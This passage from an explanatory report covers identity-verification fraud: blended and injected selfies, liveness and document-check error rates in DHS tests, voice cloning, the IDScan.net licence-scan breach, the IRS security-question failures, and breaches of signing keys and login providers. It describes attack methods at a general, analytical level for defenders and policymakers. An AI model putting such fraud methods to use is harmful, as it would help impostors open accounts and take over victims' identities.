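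It is unclear from the reporting whether he showed the images to a camera or injected them, or whether an outside verifier ran the check. The case is still good evidence that one person could repeat this fraud dozens of times at a large bank. It is weaker evidence about how often such fraud succeeds, because his carelessness exposed him and a more careful fraudster would not appear in court records. The bank's direct loss may have been modest. Prosecutors asked for €6,240 in compensation, or about €136 per account, though that figure may not include losses to anyone else.

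Hong Kong police described a similar method in 2025, when they announced arrests over bank accounts opened with lost identity cards. The suspects had allegedly merged their own features with the portraits on the cards. Arrests are weaker evidence than convictions, but these make it less likely that the Dutch case was peculiar to one bank's software.

The DHS tests of face matching compared genuine selfies with portraits of other people, so they measured how often a matcher confuses two real faces and did not reproduce this kind of attack. The technology performs well by that measure. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of 16 products met every threshold and five met DHS's stricter goals, although three products wrongly rejected more than half of the genuine matches.

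When the impostor was demographically similar to the cardholder, the median product's false matches rose elevenfold, and only seven of the 16 products kept them to an acceptable rate. Shufti, one of the better vendors, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons. Editing a selfie is a much better method than choosing victims who look a bit like the impostor, so blended faces would probably produce false matches at least this often.

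### The liveness check

Liveness checks are meant to stop fake selfies. An "active" check gives the user an instruction and relies on a fake being unable to respond properly in time. An attacker using software that alters their face in live video can follow the instruction, because they make the movement themselves. A "passive" check looks for physical traces of fakery in an ordinary selfie, so it depends on every fake leaving some. Better screens and masks leave fewer traces, and injection bypasses the camera entirely.

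DHS tested six active and 12 passive products in the same rally. According to Paravision (2026), one of the entrants, the tests used 645 volunteers, three phone models and three levels of presentation attack. The simplest attacks were printouts and screen replays, the middle level included masks and cut-out photos, and the most demanding used specialised hardware or other expensive methods.

Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of the active products kept false acceptances within the DHS threshold, but only one of the 12 passive products did. Identy.io's active check accepted no attacks but refused 6% of genuine users, narrowly missing the 5% limit on false refusals. Paravision's passive check accepted 1.7% of attacks and refused about 0.5% of genuine users. Paravision puts the next-best passive product's error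 rate at eight times its own, or roughly 14%.

These percentages look worse than averages would because, according to Incode, the runner-up among the passive products, DHS publishes each product's error on the single type of attack it handled worst. A product that stopped three types completely and missed 13% of a fourth would score 13%. The worst case is probably the right number to publish for security purposes, because an attacker who discovers which type works will stop using the others. Incode, however, presents this scoring method as a reason to look beyond the published score.

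| Check in the 2025 DHS tests | Products tested | Met the limit on false acceptance | Best rate | A weaker rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 7 | 2 | 0.88% | 13.79% |
| Face match, similar impostors | 16 | 7 | below 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Active liveness | 6 | 3 | 0% | 3.3% |
| Passive liveness | 12 | 1 | 1.7% | about 14% |

The weaker rates in the table belong mostly to vendors that were pleased enough with their results to identify themselves. The worst rates are missing from the table, so the full range is wider than it shows.

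The chance of fraud is closer to the error rate of the weakest check that can be the only real obstacle to an attack than to the product of all the error rates, because attackers can choose an approach that avoids the stronger defence. A forger who puts his own portrait on a false licence never has to fool the liveness check, and a thief with a real licence may have little trouble with the document check. Multiplying the rates would be correct only if an attacker had to beat both checks and the two were independent. He would then succeed less than 2% of the time against a document checker with an error rate of 13.79% and a liveness check with an error rate of 14%.

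Certificates can give a very different impression. Incode reports that, within about two or three months of its DHS result, it passed the highest level of a commercial laboratory's liveness test, accepting no attacks and refusing no genuine users. Incode credits rapid retraining. Retraining may explain the result, but the laboratory used a different set of attacks, and a perfect score on one set doesn't establish how a product would do on another. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, that researchers have validated many defences only on simplified benchmarks.

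Capture conditions also affect how often liveness checks refuse genuine users. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) took selfies of 634 volunteers in September 2024 and ran them through passive liveness checks from nine vendors, who had set their products to refuse 1% of genuine users. With staff guiding the capture under office lighting, seven of the nine products kept refusals below 3% on all three phones tested. Four did so when an app took the picture automatically, and only one did in dim light.

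One product refused no users under office lighting. In dim light, it refused 66% of iPhone users but only 4% of Samsung users. The study did not measure how many attacks the products accepted, but the refusals still matter for security because a service that turns away so many customers may accept more impostors in order to refuse fewer customers.

### The voice match

Some banks and call centres use voice matching when an existing customer phones. The software compares the caller's speech with a recording or a mathematical summary of the customer's voice from an earlier call. This is usually authentication, since the caller already has an account, but like the face match, it assumes that only the right person can produce a close likeness.

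Voice checks were always vulnerable to recordings, but a system could reduce the risk by asking for an unpredictable phrase, since a thief was unlikely to have a recording of the customer saying it. Generated speech removes much of that protection, because a model that has learned a voice from a sample can say any phrase in that voice. Telephone lines make detection harder by discarding some of the sound, including detail that might distinguish generated speech from a real voice.

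In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds Bank account with a generated copy of his voice, but a single test by one customer doesn't establish a success rate. Larger frauds have often fooled employees instead of software. Vinogradov recounts a 2019 case in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice and obtained a transfer of $243,000. No voice matcher was involved, so the case is evidence of how convincing voice imitation was in 2019, not of how well banks' systems resist it. The DHS rally covered documents, face matching and liveness, but not voice matching, which has had no comparable public test.

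### What NIST requires

NIST's current digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, published in 2025, treat forged media and injection as separate threats. Remote verifiers must use technical controls that increase confidence that a genuine sensor is producing the images during the session, and they must analyse submitted media for signs of manipulation. They must also use presentation attack detection when they capture faces remotely. The guidelines apply to federal agencies, and private companies follow them by choice or because a contract requires it.

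NIST sets numerical limits for the parts of the process that laboratories already know how to measure. It allows face matching no more than one false match in 10,000 comparisons. After an earlier round of tests, DHS advised buyers to choose document-checking products with error rates below 10%, and Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that NIST built this advice into SP 800-63-4. For injection and forged media, the guidelines describe controls but set no comparable error rate.

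The document limit is lenient. A checker that accepts 10% of forgeries would let through at least one of ten independent attempts about 65% of the time. But five of the seven products in the 2025 rally could not meet that limit, and a much stricter one might have left federal agencies with no vendor to buy from. The guidelines set no limit for injection because regulators can hardly set one before there is an agreed way to measure performance. DHS's new tests may help to supply that measure. Until then, two verifiers could both comply with the guidelines but differ greatly in how much injected video they catch.

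When a credential carries the issuer's digital signature, as a passport chip does, the verifier can check the signature instead of judging a picture of the document. The verifier still has to match the holder's face to the portrait on the chip, so a fake selfie remains possible.

### One method at many services

When services share a document checker with the same settings, a forger can learn from a single attempt whether a false licence will pass at all of them. Suppose 100 services each use a different checker, and each checker independently accepts 13.79% of forgeries. A forger who submits the same licence to all of them will get about 14 approvals and 86 refusals. If all 100 services use one checker with the same settings, the licence will pass either everywhere or nowhere, though the average number of approvals per forgery is the same.

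The forger can therefore keep changing the licence until one version passes, which takes about seven tries on average, and then use that version at the other 99 services without being refused again. Fraud teams investigate refusals, and in this example sharing reduces them from 86 to about six while raising approvals from 14 to 100. Real services choose different thresholds and add their own checks, which would stop some of the forger's attempts. The calculation still shows how a verifier with an unchanged error rate can become more rewarding to attack as it gains customers, apart from the fixed cost of developing a method.

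The services would also have no immediate sign that those 100 approvals were false. ABN AMRO found its fraudster because he mixed up a man and a woman.

The verifier can still notice repeated attempts that look ordinary to each individual service, as Socure did with the fraud rings. With forged media, the repeated element might be a photo background or an altered portrait that appears under 100 names.

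However, having the records in one place is not enough to catch a repeated face. All 46 of the Dutch accounts were at one bank, and the same man's features were in the selfies, but the reported discovery came from a single mismatched application. Someone has to compare each new face with earlier ones. That comparison is less reliable when a face is blended with a different victim's each time, and it requires the verifier to keep a large store of faces, which could also be stolen.

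The verifier also needs to hear from banks about what happens after it approves an application, because they are the ones that see unpaid loans and suspicious transfers. If banks report these cases promptly, the verifier can look for other approvals with the same features and retrain its model for every customer at once. Incode's account of its own improvement suggests that retraining and retesting took two or three months. A forger with a working method could open many accounts in that time, so the verifier would also need a quicker response, such as sending suspicious applications to human reviewers while it prepares the update.

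## Stolen identity records that weaken checks elsewhere

A verifier that stores faces and documents to catch repeat fraudsters also stores material that could help a thief pass checks at other companies. Suppose thieves copy a man's licence scan from the verifier his car-rental firm uses. His bank uses a different verifier, but a thief who applies to the bank in his name with the stolen scan has to fake only the selfie. The document check and the database lookup become much weaker evidence of who is applying, even though nobody has tampered with the software of the bank or its verifier.

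A report by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) describes a woman whose Social Security number leaked from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information. Scammers reportedly used it to open bank accounts and write bad cheques in her name. They also added wrong addresses to her credit report, and she had trouble getting a mortgage.

### The decline of security questions

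For years, US agencies checked online applicants by asking about their credit histories. The applicant gave a name and other details, and a credit bureau such as Equifax supplied questions from that person's file, for instance about an old loan or address. If the answers were right, the agency treated the identity as verified. GAO's *Data Protection* (2019) explains that the method assumed only the true owner of the identity would know the answers. Many agencies relied on the same few sets of files, so the bureaus acted as shared verifiers.

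The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used these questions to protect Get Transcript, a service launched in January 2014 that let taxpayers view and download their tax records. Nextgov's *After Transcript Hack, IRS Still Evaluates Stronger Sign-On Measures* (2015) reports that a credit bureau generated the questions. In May 2015 the IRS discovered that criminals were passing the check with information stolen elsewhere, so they did not need to break into the IRS or the bureau.

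According to the IRS (2016), its first count was about 114,000 accounts that criminals had gotten into. By February 2016 the total had reached 724,000, and FCW's *IG* (2016) reports that criminals tried and failed to get into another 576,000. Criminals therefore got into about 56% of the accounts they tried. Many legitimate taxpayers also failed the check, about 22% by an agency estimate cited in TIGTA's *Improvements Are Needed to Strengthen Electronic Authentication Process Controls* (2016), an audit by the inspector general who oversees the IRS.

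So 78% of honest applicants passed, compared with 56% of impostors. If one applicant in ten is an impostor, then at the rates the IRS saw, about 7% of those who pass are impostors, hardly better than the 10% before anyone answered a question. If only 5% of impostors passed, that share would be about 0.7%. The 56% figure is rough, because it counts accounts instead of attempts and some of the suspicious visitors may have been relatives or tax preparers. Harder questions would not have solved the problem, because a thief can read the details of an old loan in a stolen file, while the real borrower may have forgotten them.

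FCW reports that scammers could also find many of the answers with ordinary online search tools. TIGTA found that the IRS was not adequately monitoring its logs in July 2014, when one user tried to authenticate 902 times within 24 hours. Better monitoring would have reduced the damage even if every answer was already public.

Later checks also limited the loss. The IRS linked about 252,400 potentially fraudulent tax returns to the incident and stopped roughly three-quarters of them, which had claimed $1.55 billion. It paid $490 million on the other 63,000. A service can withstand a weak identity check if it examines what people do after they pass, though the losses here were still large.

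The inspector general warned in 2015 testimony, reported by The Tax Adviser, that data breaches and freely available information were making questions used to verify identity less secure. NIST reached a similar view, and its June 2017 guidelines effectively barred federal agencies from using such questions for sensitive applications. The breach that Equifax disclosed that September made an existing problem worse. By then, the IRS had offered many Get Transcript victims a year of free identity-theft protection from Equifax.

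The Equifax thieves took names, birth dates and Social Security numbers belonging to 143 million Americans, by the company's first count. Biometric Update reports that they also took 99 million addresses, 17.6 million driving licence numbers and thousands of images of identity documents. That list does not include loan histories, so the breach did not reveal the answer to every question agencies use to verify identity. GAO nevertheless concluded that criminals could use data from such breaches to answer these questions, which put every agency that relied on them at risk, regardless of its own security.

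Agencies were slow to stop using the questions. GAO examined six agencies in 2019 and found that only two had eliminated them, the IRS for Get Transcript and GSA for Login.gov. The Department of Veterans Affairs still used them for some people. The Social Security Administration and the Postal Service intended to reduce or end their use but had no specific plans, and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) had no plan to change. Officials objected that the alternatives were expensive and that some applicants had no mobile phone. In October 2023, six years after NIST's guidance, CMS's parent department gave GAO a plan to phase the questions out.

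One alternative GAO described is to compare a phone photo of an identity card with documentation on file. GAO considered such alternatives stronger, but stolen scans can weaken this one too.

### The IDScan.net breach

IDScan.net, a Louisiana company, checks identity documents for car-rental firms, cannabis dispensaries, entertainment venues and other businesses. On August 31, 2026, a source told the journalist Brian Krebs about Nexus, a new service advertised on a Russian cybercrime forum. The seller was offering Krebs's Virginia licence as a free sample.

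KrebsOnSecurity (2026) describes how Krebs traced the source. He asked more than a dozen friends and relatives for permission to search for their licences and found nine. Many of the image files carried a date and time, and all nine people had travelled on or very close to the dates on theirs. He first suspected airports, but on the day of his own scan he had shown airport security a passport, not his licence. His mother's scan was timestamped within seconds of his, and they had handed their licences to a Hertz clerk together.

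The security researcher Zach Edwards had not rented a car, but his licence was on Nexus too. The timestamp on the scan matched his trip to Las Vegas, where a dispensary called Planet13 had scanned the licence. IDScan.net had announced an exclusive agreement with Planet13 in 2022, and its website listed Hertz as a customer. The company's documentation also described scanning cards under infrared and ultraviolet light, and Krebs's sample included both kinds of image.

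This was good circumstantial evidence, although the customer list was not fully reliable. Caesars Entertainment, also listed, told Krebs that it had not been a client since February 2025. The FBI opened an investigation on September 1, and three days later IDScan.net acknowledged a breach. *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company's notice included an instruction to search engines not to list it.

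The current version of that notice, *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026), dates the intruder's access to April 4 through September 2, 2026, and limits the breach to VeriScan, one of the company's products. A filing with the Illinois attorney general gives the start as April 1. *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that this filing also contains a preliminary estimate of 13 to 15 million affected people. In late September, *IDScan Breach Filing* (Gonzales, 2026) reported another filing that lists 13 million.

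| | The seller | IDScan.net | Krebs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount taken | More than 153 million licences, plus other documents | 13 to 15 million people, a preliminary estimate | Nine licences found among friends and relatives, as well as his own |
| Period of access | More than a year | April 4 to September 2, 2026 | At least one scan from August 2026 |
| Source | An unnamed "major identity verification company" | Its VeriScan product | IDScan.net, from travel dates and customer records |
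| Misuse | Offered scans for sale | None known | Saw the scans on sale |

The figure of 153 million licences therefore comes from the seller. Krebs ran a blank search on Nexus, which returned about 11.5 million pages with roughly 15 results each, or some 172 million records of all kinds. That total is consistent with the advertisement, but it isn't independent confirmation because the seller also controlled the search page.

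The seller was counting records and the company was counting people, so both figures could be right if the average person appeared about 11 times, as regular customers of a dispensary might. But Krebs's searches suggest that the company's estimate of 13 to 15 million people is too low. Uren (2026), in *America's Drivers Licence Breach is a National Security Disaster*, calculates that the seller's count equals about 63% of all US licences, which would make the company's estimate only about 6% of licence holders. At that rate, a random group of 14 people would contain one victim on average, and Krebs found nine in a group of about that size. His group was made up of friends and relatives, some of whom had rented cars from the same firm, so the result casts doubt on the estimate but doesn't disprove it. Whittaker notes that IDScan.net did not explain how it reached its number. The company also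 had not seen the complete stolen set, and first counts can be far too low. The IRS's count grew more than sixfold in nine months.

The dates are easier to reconcile. Krebs's scan is dated June 2025, ten months before the company says the intruder arrived, but that is when Hertz scanned the card, not when somebody stole the image. An intruder who arrived in April 2026 could have copied it from storage. The only evidence of more than a year's access is still the seller's claim.

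At about 21 million checks a month, IDScan.net would have carried out roughly 105 million in the five months it says the intruder had access. If the seller really had 153 million licences from the company, at least about 48 million of them must have come from earlier scans or from a longer period of access.

Those old scans were available because the company kept them unless customers opted out. According to its help page, *How can I control what visitor data is collected and retained?*, new accounts collect everything and retain all records by default. These records can include high-resolution images of both sides of the card. Krebs on Security reported in December that customers on the cheapest plan could not change the retention setting, but the help page now lists automatic deletion on every plan. The default for US military cards is to delete the images, because federal law restricts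 copying the cards.

On November 23, six members of Congress from both parties wrote to IDScan.net and four other companies: Clear Secure, Intellicheck, ID.me and Persona. They asked how the firms manage and protect personal data, and urged them to collect, share and store less of it (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack*). The lawmakers treated the breach as a warning about the whole industry, with some basis. A trade group's review, described by Krebs on Security, found that ten of 26 vendors published nothing about how long they keep images of identity documents.

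### Exposure through other companies

In an earlier case, AU10TIX, another verifier, left login details exposed online for more than a year before they were discovered in 2024. The company said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the data. This kind of exposure is harder for other services to respond to than a theft in which the records are advertised for sale, because nobody can tell whether criminals have them. EFF, a digital-rights group, used the case to argue against laws requiring age checks, because these laws force people to send identity documents to such companies.

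The 2025 theft of identity documents from Discord, a chat service, involved an outside contractor. Discord estimated that about 70,000 users were affected, many of whom had submitted a document to appeal a decision about their age. Uren names the contractor as 5CA, which denied that its systems were involved. The number is far smaller than IDScan.net's, but the case shows how documents collected for one age check can end up with a company the user has never heard of. A bank would need to know about all these companies to judge which of its applicants' documents criminals might already hold.

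### Why a stolen identity is hard to replace

A service can cancel a stolen password within minutes and let the user choose another. The stolen password also doesn't work at services where the user had a different one. A licence number is harder to replace. A state can issue a new licence, but any bank, rental firm or dispensary that recorded the old number still has it on file. A verifier that checks only the image, and not the issuer's records, may accept a scan of the cancelled card until its printed expiry date.

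Theft of Social Security numbers is especially harmful because people use the same one for life. In *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers*, Palakodety (2025) argues that governments should phase out such numbers and identifies three features that together make them dangerous. Many organisations use the same number, so a thief can use it to join records from separate breaches. The law requires some organisations to collect it from nearly everyone, which creates large stores worth stealing. The number also stays valid for decades, so each new breach adds to what criminals already know. Much of the paper concerns AI models memorising identifiers from their training data, but these three features would be a problem even without AI.

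A face is permanent too, but it was never secret. A stolen answer is enough to pass a security question, but an impostor with a stolen portrait still has to get a fake selfie past the liveness check.

A licence scan also connects a person's face to a name and home address, so exposing it can do harm even if nobody uses it for fraud. Larry Baldwin, a researcher at the security firm Cybera, told Krebs that the breach could expose people fleeing domestic violence or in witness protection. Even if they move and change their names, face-matching software could connect them to the old scan. Uren adds that foreign intelligence services could use the records to identify people in other stolen databases.

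The usual compensation is credit monitoring, which IDScan.net is offering free. It can alert a victim to a new loan, but it doesn't make the stolen scan less likely to pass another identity check. It also tends to end before the risk does. The US government's protection programme for victims of the 2015 breaches at its personnel office was due to expire in September 2026. *Lawmakers propose giving 2015 OPM breach victims identity protection for life* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a bill to make the programme permanent.

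### From stolen scans to better forgeries

Some people fear a loop in which stolen scans help generative models produce better forgeries, verifiers respond by collecting more data, and thieves steal that too. The evidence for the theft is strong, since IDScan.net has confirmed it and Krebs checked samples with the people they belonged to. There is also good evidence that the seller offered the scans to criminals, but none that identifies a buyer. Nexus went offline shortly after Krebs published his story.

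The company is not aware of any misuse, but it would have trouble detecting it. A forger would use the scans at banks and shops, which would have little reason to connect a fraudulent account with a rental counter.

Forgers probably work from images of real documents, as Vinogradov's samples suggest. But that is inferred from the finished forgeries, and nobody has publicly traced a forgery to an IDScan.net record.

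According to Krebs on Security, experts warned that the infrared and ultraviolet images could serve as templates for forgeries that fool automated readers. This is plausible for the machines at rental counters and dispensaries, which shine that light on a physical card. The images would show a forger which hidden marks the machine checks for, though the forger would still need materials that react to the light as a real card does. The images matter less for remote checks, because an ordinary phone photo doesn't record these features. For remote checks, the plain scans of the front and back are the greater danger.

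The idea that stolen scans could improve generative models is also an inference, though it has some indirect support. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents and ways to detect them, describes public images of identity cards as very scarce, with genuine ones harder to find than fakes. Researchers therefore create synthetic cards to train and test their detectors. A thief with millions of scans would have much of the genuine material that commercial verifiers get from their customers.

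But a forger may not need millions of scans. The same survey describes newer methods that generate document templates from only a few examples. If those methods work well enough for criminals, forgers could have obtained enough good scans long before the IDScan.net breach. The size of the theft would then matter mainly because it gives criminals so many real identities to use.

Even without stolen records, existing tools can produce forgeries that are hard to detect. For *FantasyID*, Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) designed imitation identity cards with the faces of real people, then altered them using available generative tools. Four leading forgery detectors struggled with the results. These were published research detectors, and a commercial verifier's might do better. Training on genuine scans might also help a model reproduce the forensic details that Vinogradov found missing,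 but neither study tested this. A direct test would compare how well forgeries from the same model fool verifiers in actual use before and after such training.

The last part of the loop, in which better forgeries lead verifiers to collect more data, is also unproven. The move from security questions to identity documents is a partial precedent, because agencies replaced information that thieves had stolen with information they could also steal. But many of the scans at IDScan.net have simpler origins, such as Illinois's requirement that dispensaries electronically scan every customer's identity card. Illinois sets no limit on how long anyone may keep the image.

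## Forged approvals after a breach of a login or certificate provider

Someone who can forge a provider's signed approvals can skip a verifier's checks, which a thief with only a stolen licence scan would still have to pass. In 2023, intruders used a stolen Microsoft signing key to get into the mailboxes of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China.

### What a signature proves

A provider signs its assertions with a private key, and services check them with a mathematically linked public key. In the widely used RSA method, the public key consists of two numbers, n and e, and the private key is a third number, d. To sign a message represented by the number m, the provider raises m to the power d, divides by n and keeps the remainder as the signature. The service raises the signature to the power e, divides by n and checks that the remainder is m.

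Suppose n is 33, e is 3 and d is 7. To sign message 4, the provider calculates 4^7, or 16,384, and divides it by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The service then calculates 16^3, or 4,096, which leaves 4 when divided by 33. This matches the message, so the service accepts the signature. With numbers this small, anyone could find the signature by trying all 33 possibilities. Real values of n are hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to forge a signature without d.

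The service's calculation uses only the message, the signature and the public key, so the result doesn't depend on who signed, on which computer, or whether anyone had logged in first. A thief who has copied d and signs message 4 also gets 16. Checking the signature more carefully can't reveal the theft, because it is the same signature the real owner would have produced.

A service can still check whether the signer has any authority over the account. A company's payroll system, for example, should not accept a valid signature from a provider that only handles consumer email. In three of the five cases below, the software either had no such limit or failed to enforce it.

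### DigiNotar

Websites prove their identity with certificates, which are signed statements that a particular public key belongs to a domain such as google.com. Companies called certificate authorities sign them, and browsers come with a list of authorities to trust. In 2011, browsers normally accepted a certificate for any website from any authority on their list. DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, was on those lists, so anyone who controlled its signing systems could impersonate Google to most of the world's browsers.

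Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) at Fox-IT, a security firm that DigiNotar had called in, reconstructed the break-in for the Dutch government in *Black Tulip*. The intruder got into the company's outer network on June 17, 2011, reached the certificate servers on July 1 and issued the first forged certificate on July 10. DigiNotar kept its private keys in a separate hardware device, but the intruder didn't need to copy them. Once staff had activated a key with a smartcard, the intruder could use the compromised servers to make the device sign anything.

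On July 19 DigiNotar's staff repaired a routine test, which then revealed certificates that did not match the company's records. Over the next eight days they revoked the forgeries they could find, and they believed they had contained the problem. But they had missed one that covered all of Google's sites.

From August 4, an attacker used that certificate on a large scale to intercept connections to Google, almost entirely in Iran. Victims' browsers checked with DigiNotar's server whether the certificate was still valid. Under the standard practice of the time, the server could return "good" for any serial number that DigiNotar had not revoked, including numbers missing from its own records. It returned "good" for the forged Google certificate 654,313 times, to 298,140 internet addresses. The number of people affected is uncertain because several people can share an address, one person can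 use several, and some old browsers did not make the check.

Google's Chrome browser exposed the interception because it applied an extra check to certificates for Google's own sites. A Gmail user in Iran saw Chrome's warning and posted about it on a Google support forum on August 28. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, 41 days after it first discovered forgeries. Even after the revocation, the attacker might have gone on using any stolen passwords or login cookies.

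Investigators identified 531 forged certificates under 53 names, including Facebook, Microsoft's update service and the CIA. Only the Google certificate shows signs of mass use. A few serial numbers that investigators could not match to any certificate received up to 231 requests each, which might have come from small attacks or just testing.

The list of 531 is also incomplete because the intruder controlled the servers that held DigiNotar's logs and had tampered with the logs. Some forgeries might have carried the same serial numbers and dates as genuine certificates. Nobody could tell which DigiNotar certificates were safe, so browser makers stopped trusting all of them, and the company was bankrupt by September 20. Certificate Transparency, a later system of public logs, makes it harder to issue a certificate without the website's owner finding out.

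### RSA SecurID

The security company RSA sold small devices called SecurID tokens that display a changing login code. The token and the customer's server each calculate the code from a secret number called a seed. Unlike a digital signature, this method requires both sides to have the same secret. A thief who has the seed can calculate the code without the device, but usually also needs the user's name and PIN to log in.

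On March 17, 2011, RSA disclosed an attack on its systems that it had discovered in progress. In an open letter that day, it told customers that the stolen information did not allow a "successful direct attack" on them but could weaken SecurID as part of a broader attack. RSA did not reveal what the information was. According to Threatpost's *How the RSA Attackers Swung and Missed at Lockheed Martin*, the attackers had obtained the seed database.

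The RSA breach could have affected many users. Dark Reading's *RSA Breach Leaves Customers Bracing for Worst* reported that RSA had more than 70% of the two-factor authentication market and had shipped some 25 million devices.

The one confirmed follow-up attack hit Lockheed Martin, an American defence contractor, in May. According to Threatpost, the attackers first broke into one of Lockheed's suppliers and then entered Lockheed's network as an authenticated user. Lockheed Martin (2011) reported in a press release that its staff detected the attack "almost immediately" on May 21 and that no customer, programme or employee data was compromised. But Steve Adegbite, its director of cybersecurity, says "We almost missed it" in Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013), explaining that his team first took the intruder for a new colleague. Both accounts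 may be true if the confusion was brief, but the second makes the outcome look less certain.

ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011) quotes a letter in which RSA confirmed on June 2 that Lockheed's attackers had used data stolen from RSA. The company then offered to replace certain customers' tokens. Bobby Kuzma, a security consultant quoted in eWeek's *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack*, argued that RSA should have replaced tokens immediately. The attack on Lockheed came 65 days after the first disclosure, which supports his argument, although replacing millions of physical devices would have taken time.

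eWeek also mentions reports of attacks on two other contractors, L-3 Communications and Northrop Grumman, at around the same time. But RSA's chairman, Coviello (2011), in *Written Testimony*, to a House committee that October, knew of only one attack in which the stolen information had been a factor.

### Microsoft's stolen signing key

The best-documented key theft is the 2023 intrusion by Storm-0558, a group that investigators link to the Chinese government. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel with members from industry, describes it in detail in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

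Microsoft created the stolen key in 2016 to sign assertions, which it calls tokens, for consumer accounts. It planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it still replaced consumer keys by hand and stopped replacing them that year after the manual process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

The key should have opened only consumer mailboxes. Microsoft had begun listing its consumer and business keys at the same address, at customers' request, but had not adequately updated the software that needed to tell them apart. As a result, its business email service, Exchange Online, accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. This let Storm-0558 open essentially any Exchange Online account. The group accessed accounts at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State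 Department alone.

The State Department was the first victim to notice the intrusion. Its security staff had written an alert, called "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on a detailed log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. It had produced false alarms before, but staff investigated this time and contacted Microsoft on June 16, a month after the first known intrusion on May 15. The intrusion may have started earlier, but the usual logs went back only 30 days.

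Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting devices from victims on Microsoft's initial advice. Microsoft did not realise until June 26 that someone was signing tokens with its key. But according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft had invalidated the key on June 24, so the order of events is unclear. Once the key was out of use, every new attempt to sign with it pointed to the intruder.

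Other victims had trouble working out what they had lost. Microsoft told the Commerce Department that the group had accessed the department's data on June 21, but logs later showed access on June 6. Microsoft could turn on the premium log for victims, but it could not supply records it had never collected. Some people mistook Microsoft's warnings for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought an email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent, so he changed it without using the link. He learned of the intrusion from the FBI a month later.

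Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft, including a quantum computer capable of breaking the cryptography, but had not established how or when it happened by the end of the review. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation involving a file saved when a signing system crashed. It soon realised it had no evidence that any such file contained the key, but did not correct the post until March 2024, leaving customers with the false impression that it knew how the key was stolen. A provider that doesn't know how a key was stolen can't be sure a replacement is safe from the same thief.

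### Okta's support system

Okta provides login services to more than 18,000 organisations. The 2023 attackers got into its customer support system rather than stealing a signing key. Customers had uploaded recordings of browser activity there so that Okta could diagnose faults, and some contained session tokens. A session token is data a browser sends after sign-in so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every page. Anyone who holds one can continue the session, however strong the original authentication was.

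Okta's security chief, Bradbury (2023), reports in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* that the intruder had access from September 28 to October 17 and opened files belonging to 134 customers. The intruder used tokens from those files to hijack sessions at five of them. An employee had saved the password for a support-system account in a personal Google profile, and someone probably stole it by compromising that profile or the employee's own device.

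The password company 1Password reported suspicious activity to Okta on September 29, one day after the intruder got in. Okta suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Five Lessons Learned from Okta's Support Site Breach*, 1Password was assured that Okta was safe, so it focused on the employee who had uploaded its file. BeyondTrust, another security company, contacted Okta on October 2.

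For 14 days, Okta's investigators checked the wrong log entries. They looked at records of files opened through a support case, but opening a file from the general list of files created a different type of record. On October 13, BeyondTrust gave them an IP address that the intruder had used, which led them to the right entries. Okta disabled the compromised account four days later.

Two Okta customers, BeyondTrust and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, had already acted on their own. The intruder tried to use BeyondTrust's token within 30 minutes of the upload, but a security setting that BeyondTrust had changed from the default hindered the attempt. Cloudflare detected the intrusion more than 24 hours before Okta notified it, according to a company statement quoted by Cybersecurity Dive.

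Okta's first account of the damage was incomplete. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) reported in late November that the attackers had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly everyone who used the support system. These details would help a criminal write convincing phishing emails to the people who manage logins at thousands of organisations, though the details themselves don't let anyone sign in.

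### The Entra ID flaw

In July 2025 a security researcher found a flaw in Entra ID, the system Microsoft's business customers use to manage logins. *One Token to rule them all* (2025), the researcher's own account, explains that an attacker could have impersonated any user in almost any organisation on Entra ID, including its most powerful administrators. The attacker would not have needed to steal anything, because an old Microsoft interface failed to check that a token came from the organisation whose data it was being used to open. Customers had no setting that could have blocked the attack.

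The researcher tested the flaw only on accounts he was allowed to access and reported it to Microsoft on July 14. Microsoft released a fix worldwide on July 17. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the flaw's entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, gives it the maximum severity score of 10.

Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal records. Outsiders can't see what those records contain, so they can't judge how reassuring this is. According to *One Token to rule them all*, an attacker who only read directory data would have left no trace in the victim's logs. Most changes would have left a trace, but it would have looked like an administrator's work. An attacker who took over accounts would therefore have been easier to find than one who only copied lists of staff and devices.

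The flaw resembles the one that made the 2023 key theft so serious. In both cases, Microsoft's software accepted credentials outside the part of the system where they should have worked. The second flaw was in a different, older component and remained there for two years after the first became public.

### Possible and actual reach

| Case | What the intruder obtained | What it allowed | Potentially exposed | Known to be attacked | Who noticed first | Time |
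|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
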